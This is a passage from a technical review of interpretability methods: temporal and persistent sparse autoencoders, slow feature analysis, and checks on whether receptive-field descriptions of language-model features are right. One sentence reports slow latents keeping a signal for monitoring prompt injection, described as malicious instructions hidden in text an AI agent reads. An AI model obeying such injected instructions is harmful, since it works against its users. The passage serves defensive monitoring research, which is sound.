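The methods so far measure how an existing feature depends on the past. Another approach is to train the dictionary so that some of its latents track slowly changing content, such as a document's topic. Some SAEs are trained to keep latents similar from one token to the next, and others average the model's vectors over a long span. A third design carries part of each latent's value forward, and it is the only one of the three that gives latents their own memory.

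### Slow feature analysis

When an object moves across the visual field, the light at any one point changes quickly, but the object stays the same. Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, turned this observation into a learning method. As *How slow is slow?* (2009) formulates it, the method looks for a function $g$ whose output $y(t) = g(x(t))$ changes as slowly as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \langle \dot y^2 \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle y \rangle = 0, \;\; \langle y^2 \rangle = 1,$$

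where the angle brackets denote an average over time. Without the condition on $\langle y^2 \rangle$, a constant output would win.

For discrete steps, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathbb{E}[(y_t - y_{t-1})^2] = 2(1 - \rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring outputs. A feature whose values are independent from step to step scores 2. The French feature from the first section has a correlation of 0.89, so it scores 0.22 after rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1.

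The function $g$ takes only the current input, so it needs no memory to produce a slow output like that of the French feature. Wiskott and Sejnowski stacked several such functions into a simple model of the visual system. After only a few training examples, the model learned to recognise one-dimensional objects regardless of their position or size.

### Rewarding similarity between neighbours

The Temporal SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues apply a similar principle to language models. They assign 20% of the latents to a high-level group before training. This group is trained to reconstruct the model's vector as well as possible on its own, and the other 80% reconstruct what it misses. A contrastive loss also encourages the group to have similar activations on adjacent tokens.

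Let $u_i$ be the high-level activations at one token and $u_i'$ those at the token before it, for pair $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{e^{s(u_i,\, u_i')}}{\sum_j e^{s(u_i,\, u_j')}},$$

plus the same expression with the two tokens' roles exchanged, where $s$ is cosine similarity. The loss falls when neighbours resemble each other more than they resemble tokens from other pairs. The comparison with other pairs prevents a constant output, as the variance condition does in slow feature analysis.

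The encoder still takes only the current vector, so the French feature would suit the high-level group well despite its one-token window.

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and tested them on text from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The tests used probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from the latents. Probes on Temporal SAEs identified a question's subject, and which question a token came from, much better than probes on standard SAEs. Both identified parts of speech about equally well. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, with 94% of the variance explained on Pythia, compared with 95% for the standard designs.

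In an ablation on Pythia, the team changed the training pairs, contrasting each token with a random earlier one up to about 25 positions back. Accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 percentage points, while accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10. The timescale of the high-level latents therefore depends partly on how the researcher chooses these pairs.

The team also replaced the contrastive loss with the squared difference between neighbouring activations, which is close to slow feature analysis without the variance condition. Accuracy fell by 7 points for the subject and 10 points for the question.

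To measure smoothness, Bhalla and colleagues take each latent's largest jump between adjacent tokens and divide it by the change in the model's vector. Lower scores mean smoother latents. On Pythia, the high-level group scored 0.09 and the low-level group 0.17, but the whole dictionary scored 0.12, the same as one of the two standard SAEs. The loss seems to have sorted the latents by smoothness more than it made them smoother overall.

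That sorting did not fully replicate. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and got the same scores on Gemma (0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the low-level group), but the order reversed on Pythia (0.18 and 0.11). The small loss in reconstruction quality may not generalize either. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that every contrastive variant tested on video reconstructed worse than a standard SAE, although probe accuracy rose from 19.1% to as much as 21.3%.

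When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, some latents from an earlier text stayed active in a later one, which suggests that the language model has memory. Running the later text alone would show whether that text activates these latents. If it does not, the language model must have carried the information across the boundary, because the Temporal SAE has no state.

### Averaging over a turn or a chunk

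*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* questions whether high-level features vary smoothly, because latents for concepts often activate at scattered positions. A latent that activates on every tenth token would have a slowness score of 2.2, worse than random noise. A loss that compares adjacent tokens would tend to discourage this latent, even if the latent reliably tracks the topic.

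The paper's alternative is to average the model's vectors over a turn, meaning one message in a conversation, and train an SAE to reconstruct the average:

$$\bar z = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} z_t,$$

where $T$ is the set of positions in the turn. The SAE uses about 128 latents for the whole turn, however long it is. The average acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps content spread over many positions and suppresses details of single tokens.

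Feeding the average to an ordinary SAE does not work well. Suppose a latent's input is 2 on every tenth token and 0 elsewhere, and the latent activates only when its input exceeds 0.5. Its average input is 0.2, so the latent would stay inactive. In the paper's tests on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary SAE reconstructed turn averages with a normalised error of 0.355, compared with 0.097 for the SAE trained on such averages.

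A language model then judged which SAE's latent descriptions gave a more complete account of a turn, using a 24-field summary as the reference. Turn-averaged latents won 87.9% of the comparisons, but they were worse at distinguishing turns. When the judge used the descriptions to pick the right turn out of ten, it was correct 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95.0% with ordinary latents ranked by their highest activation.

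The coverage result depends somewhat on the judge's settings. When the researchers supplied the first part of the judge's answer, the win rate for turn averages fell to 49.1%, about chance, but turn averages still won under three other settings. They also did better on a separate measure based on text embeddings, by a smaller margin.

Averaging discards the lags needed to describe a temporal receptive field. It gives every position in the turn the same weight, including the last, so the latent has no reference position from which to measure lag. Any information about order has to come from the vectors themselves.

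In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B using vectors averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. One SAE reconstructed a chunk's average vector, and another predicted the average of the neighbouring chunk. In a random sample of 1,000 latents, 34.8% of those from the first SAE represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE. The second SAE was best at matching chunks from the same document that shared few words. It ranked the right chunk in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a Temporal SAE.

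### One decay rate per latent

Luo and colleagues wanted to learn each latent's timescale from the data instead of setting it through a preassigned group or a chosen span. They first applied their persistence measure $R(\tau)$ to standard SAEs, at lags from 1 to 512 tokens. Persistence fell roughly as a power law, with an exponent of 0.32 in natural documents and about 0.9 in control sequences stitched together from different documents. On these curves, persistence at 512 tokens is 14% of its value at lag 1 in natural text and about 0.4% in the control.

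Their Persistent SAE gives each latent a state that decays at its own rate:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda)\, a_t.$$

Here $a_t$ is the new activation, which the encoder computes from the current vector alone, and $h_t$ is the state, which the decoder uses to reconstruct the model's vector. Each latent has one learned coefficient $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.999. With 16,384 latents, this adds 16,384 parameters, compared with about 1.07 billion for the attention layer in the Temporal Feature Analyzer.

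The fading average of legal vocabulary from the section on single-position explanations has this form, with $\lambda = 0.9$. At the comma after ten legal words, the state is 0.586 but the new activation is 0. Recording the two numbers separately would prevent an explainer from attributing the state to the comma, provided that the encoder does output 0 there.

Most learned coefficients are small. The median on Pythia-160M is about 0.13, which gives the state a half-life ($\ln 0.5 / \ln \lambda$) of about a third of a token. The median rises with model size, to 0.338 for Pythia-12B, but the half-life is still less than one token. The paper's examples of slow latents on Gemma have coefficients between 0.77 and 0.92, or half-lives of about 3 to 8 tokens. The starting value of $\lambda$ made little difference.

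Reconstruction was about as good as with standard SAEs, explaining 93% of the variance on Pythia and 73% on Gemma. However, the decoder receives more nonzero values, because values carried over from earlier tokens do not count towards the limit on active latents. On Pythia, about 22 latents activate at each token, but about 476 have a nonzero state. Keeping only the 20 largest states lowered the explained variance from 93.3% to 92.1%, so most of the carried values contribute little.

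### What the slow latents contain

Luo and colleagues call a latent "slow" if its $\lambda$ is in the top 1% and "fast" if it is in the bottom half. To score explanations, they had a language model describe each latent's new activations and then predict where they would occur in other text.

| | Pythia, fast | Pythia, slow | Gemma, fast | Gemma, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
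| Largest jump, new activation | 0.215 | 0.206 | 0.202 | 0.263 |
| Largest jump, state | 0.195 | 0.047 | 0.175 | 0.034 |

The slow latents' new activations are no smoother than those of a standard SAE, which scores about 0.15. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the slow latents' smoothness comes from the averaging. The lower explanation scores are consistent with the idea that single positions are a poor guide to features that follow context. But the scores cover only $a_t$, so they do not show whether a language model could explain what the state accumulates.

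After adjusting for how common each kind of token is, fast latents activate more often at nouns and slow latents more often at punctuation and conjunctions. The comma problem therefore recurs in a different form. The model has already gathered context into its vector at the comma, and the encoder detects that context there, so the new activation itself falls on a token that did not cause it.

Slow latents contain information about the subject of a text. Luo and colleagues concatenated exam questions from five subjects and trained a probe to identify the current subject at each token. On Gemma, the probe reached an AUC of 0.80 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) using the slowest 1% of latents, compared with 0.56 using a random 1% and 0.83 using the whole dictionary.

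Simple averaging explains part of this. When the researchers applied the same update with $\lambda = 0.9$ to every latent of a standard SAE, the whole dictionary reached 0.91 but reconstructed only 25% of the variance, or 33% with a refitted decoder. The Persistent SAE avoids this loss while concentrating the subject information in a small group of its slowest latents.

In a test of monitoring for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads), slow latents retained a clearer signal than standard SAEs did for up to 350 tokens after the injection.

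### Why the decay rate is not a receptive field

Carried state can explain very little of the signal at 350 tokens. With $\lambda = 0.918$, the largest coefficient among the paper's examples, only about one part in ten trillion of an activation remains after 350 tokens ($0.918^{350}$). Unless the relevant latents have coefficients above roughly 0.99, they must have activated again. Luo and colleagues attribute the signal to both carried state and repeated activation, which they note may reflect earlier context stored in the model's vectors.

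A latent can stay active across many tokens whether its integration window is short or long. Suppose that one latent's ideal value is 1 throughout a document because every word is French, so its integration window is one token. Another's is 1 throughout because a tag at the start declared the language and the model copied this information to every later position, so it depends on the start of the document. The SAE trains on the model's vectors, so if the two latents have the same series of values, training does not favor different decay rates for them.

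The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. The latent that activates on a closing bracket more than forty tokens after its opening bracket needs a $\lambda$ near zero, because its value is useful at only one position.

The chunk experiments are direct evidence that persistence does not require memory. Wang and colleagues measured how much more often a latent was active in both chunks of a pair when the chunks were adjacent than when they came from different documents. The language model processed each chunk separately, with no attention between chunks, so only recurring content could produce the excess. The SAE trained to predict neighbouring chunks had the largest excess of the five designs tested.

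Luo and colleagues' own tests on standard SAEs suggest that the current vector contains most of what past activations could add. When they added each latent's activation from one token earlier to the reconstruction, with a fitted weight, the error fell by only 0.89% on Pythia and 0.40% on Gemma. At a lag of 16 tokens, the gain on Gemma was about 0.02%. Activations from unrelated text gave no improvement, so the small gain depended on the real context.

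The decay rate is still somewhat useful for ranking latents by persistence. When Luo and colleagues divided the latents into five groups by $\lambda$, groups with larger $\lambda$ had higher measured persistence at all lags. But typical latents have half-lives of a few tokens at most, while measured persistence extends over hundreds of tokens. A large $\lambda$ can identify latents worth testing by context replacement, but the test is still necessary.

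### Comparison with a history kernel

The update resembles a GLM in which the feature's own past has a weight of $\lambda$ at lag 1 and no weight at longer lags, so the effect of an activation is always positive and fades exponentially. A GLM's history kernel can have a separate weight at each lag, which lets it represent patterns that a single $\lambda$ can't, such as a pause after each activation or an effect that peaks five tokens later.

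The two also fit different targets. A history kernel predicts the feature's next value, whereas $\lambda$ helps reconstruct the model's whole vector, together with a new activation that already contains information about the current token. In the regression on the French feature, the history weight fell from 0.89 to zero once the current word was included. Information about the current token probably keeps most values of $\lambda$ small in a similar way, although the limit on new activations makes it useful to carry some earlier activations forward.

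The SAE's past state causally affects its present state, as in a recurrent layer. But changing the SAE's state doesn't change the language model's vectors, so this intervention provides no evidence about the model's own memory.

### Boundaries and long timescales

A fixed exponential decay also cannot reset. With $\lambda = 0.918$, 36% of the old state remains after a new 12-token sentence, whether or not the subject has changed. The carried part of the window is therefore position-yoked, whereas windows in the later layers of GPT-2 were partly structure-yoked. A gate that depended on the current token could clear the state at a full stop.

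Luo and colleagues argue that the state adapts anyway, because old latents fade while new ones activate. They joined one sentence from each of four subjects and compared the slow latents' states at every pair of tokens. The average similarity was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. The difference was 0.14 for a Temporal SAE's high-level group and 0.03 for the slow latents' new activations. The test used a single sequence, and averaging makes nearby states alike. It shows that the old subject fades quickly enough to distinguish the segments, but not that the state resets.

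The length of the training sequences limits how slow a latent can become. Each sequence is 256 tokens long, and the state starts at zero. If a latent has a constant new activation, its state reaches a fraction $1 - \lambda^t$ of its final level after $t$ tokens. By the end of the sequence, this is 92% for $\lambda = 0.99$ but only 23% for $\lambda = 0.999$. A latent that tracked content over a thousand tokens would stay far below its final level throughout every training sequence, and the reconstruction loss would penalise it for that.

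Luo and colleagues tested sequence lengths from 32 to 512 tokens on Pythia. From the shortest to the longest, the median $\lambda$ rose by only about 0.03, to 0.151, and the 95th percentile by about 0.11, to 0.502, so short sequences do not explain why most latents are fast. But longer sequences would most affect the slowest 1% of latents, which lie above the 95th percentile. Carrying the state over from one stretch of a document to the next during training, instead of resetting it to zero, would remove the warm-up penalty.

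## Testing whether a receptive-field description is right

Researchers can compute a decay rate, a kernel or an integration window for almost any feature, even when the result describes the feature incorrectly. Physiologists can rarely check the description, because they don't know the circuit behind their recordings. In an artificial network, researchers can read every weight, change any activation and rerun the same input. They can also build a network that follows a chosen rule and test whether a method recovers that rule.

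### Trying neuroscience's tools on artificial networks

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes using artificial networks to test neuroscientists' analysis tools, including the regressions and tuning measurements that physiologists apply to neurons. A researcher applies a tool to a trained network, uses the result to predict the outcome of an experiment, and runs the experiment. Lindsay grades the outcome on four levels: an uninterpretable result, an interpretable one that suggests no experiment, one that suggests an experiment, and one that the experiment confirms. For example, an analysis of a digit classifier might separate activity patterns for the digit from patterns for noise in the image. Removing the noise patterns should then make the classifier more accurate.

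Lindsay prefers trained networks to artificial data with a known answer, because analysts who know the answer can be biased towards it. Artificial data also tend to contain the simple mechanisms that people already expect. But nobody knows the true algorithm of a trained network, so a confirmed prediction supports a description but doesn't show that it is complete. Constructed cases such as the parity feature are still the clearest way to find out what a method misses.

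Lindsay also imagined a large table of results for many tools on many networks. *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, a follow-up from Northeastern University, argues again for such tests, but no one seems to have published the table. Work since then consists of separate studies, several of which test whether a good fit identifies the right model.

### Known networks in place of brains

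Vision researchers often rank artificial networks by how well they predict recordings from monkeys' brains. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew and checked whether the candidate with the same architecture ranked first. The six candidates were three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a recurrent network (CORnet-S), a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which combines image patches through fully connected layers. Each candidate except the MLP-Mixer had different starting weights from the target with the same architecture.

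One study compared two scores for identifying a target network's architecture from a set of candidates, using 3,200 images of synthetic objects. The first score uses linear regression to predict each target unit's responses from a candidate's layer, then takes the median correlation between predicted and actual responses. The second, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares whole layers by checking whether images that produce similar responses in one also do so in the other. Regression favoured the right architecture for most layers but a wrong one for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. It sometimes matched ResNet18 to CORnet-S, which would suggest recurrent connections that ResNet18 doesn't have. CKA ranked the right architecture first for every target, although some wrong ones scored nearly as high.

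A more general question is whether a system uses convolution or attention. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets that were not among these 26 networks. In many layers, the two families' scores did not differ significantly.

| Target | Layers with no significant difference, regression | Layers with no significant difference, CKA |
|---|---|---|
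| VGG13 (convolutional) | 3 | 1 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 6 | 7 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 1 | 7 |

AlexNet also predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Regression scores on brain data may therefore be too close to their ceiling to distinguish architectures well.

Still images reveal little about time, but *Dynamics Based Neural Encoding with Inter-Intra Region Connectivity* (2024) ran a similar test with networks trained on video. Video models predicted a video transformer better than image models did, and the reverse held for an image transformer. But when the target was ResNet-50, an image network, the image models' advantage was significant in only three layers. Regression can therefore detect whether a network processes frames together, but not reliably.

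The choice of images also mattered. To measure how clearly a score picks out the right architecture, Han and colleagues used the index

$$\frac{s_{\text{match}} - \bar s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{match}} + \bar s_{\text{other}}},$$

where $s_{\text{match}}$ is the score of the matching network and $\bar s_{\text{other}}$ is the average score of the others. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give an index of 0.2. Photographs and synthetic objects gave higher values than textures and noise for every target. However, there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 in each of the other sets, which may account for some of the difference.

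### Recovering a circuit from its responses

Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits*, had more success with simulated circuits modelled on the retina. They showed images to circuits with 36 or 96 connections, recorded the outputs and trained a second network to reproduce them. They then compared the second network's weights $W$ with the true weights $W^*$:

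$$R = \frac{2\, W \cdot W^*}{|W|^2 + |W^*|^2}.$$

A perfect match gives $R = 1$. With enough data and about 500 adjustable weights, $R$ reached at least 0.9 for all the circuits. In another simulation, the second network contained the parts of four candidate circuits, and training selected the right one every time.

The two studies reach different conclusions largely because they start from different knowledge. Bagherian and colleagues gave the second network the right layers and response curves, ruled out many connections in advance, and specified whether each remaining connection was excitatory or inhibitory. Recovery failed when they left out this last piece of information. Han and colleagues had to infer the architecture from responses alone. Someone who fits a kernel to a feature deep in a language model is closer to Han and colleagues' situation, unless they use what they know about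 the network's layers.

The best stimuli differed too. To reach a score of 0.9, Bagherian and colleagues needed about 400 random checkerboards or 630 photographs. If the architecture is already right and only the weights are unknown, independent inputs help, as they do for the STA. Distinguishing between trained vision networks may instead require images that activate the networks' learned features.

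### Good predictions from a wrong mechanism

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, illustrate the gap between predicting and explaining. They simulated the circuit that a young zebrafish uses to follow visual motion, then had a language model write and refine programs to predict the activity of the circuit's 36 units. They trained the programs on three motion patterns and held back a fourth.

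| | Error on familiar patterns | Error on the new pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Best unconstrained program | 0.00005 | 0.13995 |
| Best program given the wiring | 0.00001 | 0.00027 |

The unconstrained program's error was about 2,800 times as large on the new pattern. It largely ignored the input that one group of neurons receives from an earlier group and relied instead on nonexistent connections within the group. Anyone who inspected this program would conclude that the neurons have a memory, although they respond only to their current input. The second program was given which connections exist but not how strong they are, and it recovered the signs and relative sizes of their strengths. The best unconstrained program was an extreme case. The median error on the new pattern among the top 50 was 0.008, still far above the 0.0003 for programs given the wiring.

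Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar gap in small transformers trained to close brackets in the right order. They simplified the attention step by keeping only four dimensions of the queries and keys. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns but diverged considerably on new ones, where the original was still almost always right. A simplified model can also overstate what the original can do. When they made each position attend to a single token, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

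A description that fails on new inputs may still be right for the inputs it was fitted to. In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) fitted LN models to 172 cells in marmoset retinas. Models fitted to noise predicted responses to films less well than models fitted to films did, and vice versa. The gap remained even when the researchers carried over only the spatial filter and refitted the temporal filter and output curve. In one cell type, the receptive field was larger during films. A trained network's weights do not adapt in this way, but gates and attention can also give a feature a different kernel for each kind of text.

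### Five checks on one feature

No published study seems to have applied all of the checks below to a single feature. The sequence combines methods from the work above, and the feature and its numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose an SAE latent tracks the legal sense of the word "sentence". Its activation is 1 on "sentence" if a court word, such as "judge" or "jury", appears in the preceding 50 tokens, and 0 everywhere else. A researcher who doesn't know this rule studies the latent on newspaper text, where 95% of the uses of "sentence" meet the condition.

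| Check | False description it catches |
|---|---|
| Held-out prediction | Court words |
| Untrained model | "Sentence" straight after "life" |
| Shuffled context | "Sentence" in any context |
| New kind of text | "Sentence" after "years" |
| Direct edits | "Sentence" after the name of a crime |

**Held-out prediction.** The description "court words" fails on new passages because the latent is inactive on "judge" and "jury" themselves. It is plausible because the top excerpts are full of such words. Random passages may contain too few of them to reveal the error, so the test should also include passages written to fit the description. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 GPT-2 neurons this way, all with descriptions that had simulation scores of at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the inputs that fitted its description, and only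 50% of the inputs that activated it fitted the description.

**Untrained model.** One can check whether an entry in the additive table reflects something the model learned by repeating the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights. Because "sentence" often follows "life", the table has an entry for "life" at lag 1, just as "New" had one for a York feature. A latent in the random copy that responds to "sentence" alone would have nearly the same entry, so the entry is no evidence that the trained model has learned the phrase "life sentence".

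This control also matters for explanation scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In many settings, descriptions of latents from the trained and randomised models scored about equally well in fuzzing tests. However, latents from the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A high score for the description "the word 'sentence'" would therefore not show that the latent reflects anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends comparisons with a model that has only one block randomised or with a partly trained model, because each tests a different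 alternative explanation.

**Shuffled context.** In the newspapers, the description "'sentence' in any context" would correlate with the latent's activation at about 0.97. Replacing the text before each "sentence" with text from another passage would show that the description is wrong. If 10% of random 50-token stretches contain a court word, the latent would be active on 10% of the uses instead of 95%. Shuffling only the order of the preceding 50 tokens would leave the activation at 1, which would rule out any description that requires "judge" at a particular lag.

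**New kind of text.** Crime reports often mention "years", as in "ten years in prison". Suppose "years" comes before 90% of the legal uses of "sentence" in newspapers and 10% of the other uses. The description "'sentence' after 'years'" is then right for 90% of uses. Exchanging contexts within the newspapers might not expose the mistake, because "years" and court words still occur together. But a novel might contain a line such as "For years he could not finish a sentence." If 20% of the uses in novels are legal and "years" comes before 30% of both kinds, the description is right for only 62% of uses, while predicting that the latent is never active would be right for 80%. Testing on a new kind of text also catches a latch described as a fading average, because the fitted time constant changes with how often the switching tokens occur.

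**Direct edits.** The names of crimes may appear alongside court words in newspapers, novels and legal judgments, so the description "'sentence' after the name of a crime" could predict the feature's activation well in all three. Changing "murder" to "wedding" while keeping the court words leaves the activation at 1, which shows that the description is wrong. Replacing all the court words lowers the activation to 0, and adding "judge" to a passage about grammar raises it to 1. If a passage has two court words, replacing only one changes nothing because the other is enough, so a researcher who edits one word at a time could reject the true rule. Edits within single passages also distinguish a feature that copies one marked token from one that averages a hundred tokens.

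Editing provides information that observation may not contain. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that two systems can behave identically when left alone but respond differently to an outside input, so no amount of passive recording would reveal the difference.

The number of edited passages matters too. In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), estimates from 100 prompts supported false claims 38% of the time when the true value was close to the threshold. For a real latent less tidy than this one, suppose we accept a description if the edit works in at least 90% of the passages tested. If the edit's true success rate is 88%, a test on 100 passages would still accept the description about a third of the time.

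Removing all court words and then inserting a single "judge" at different lags would also reveal this latent's window, because the activation would drop from 1 to 0 after lag 50.
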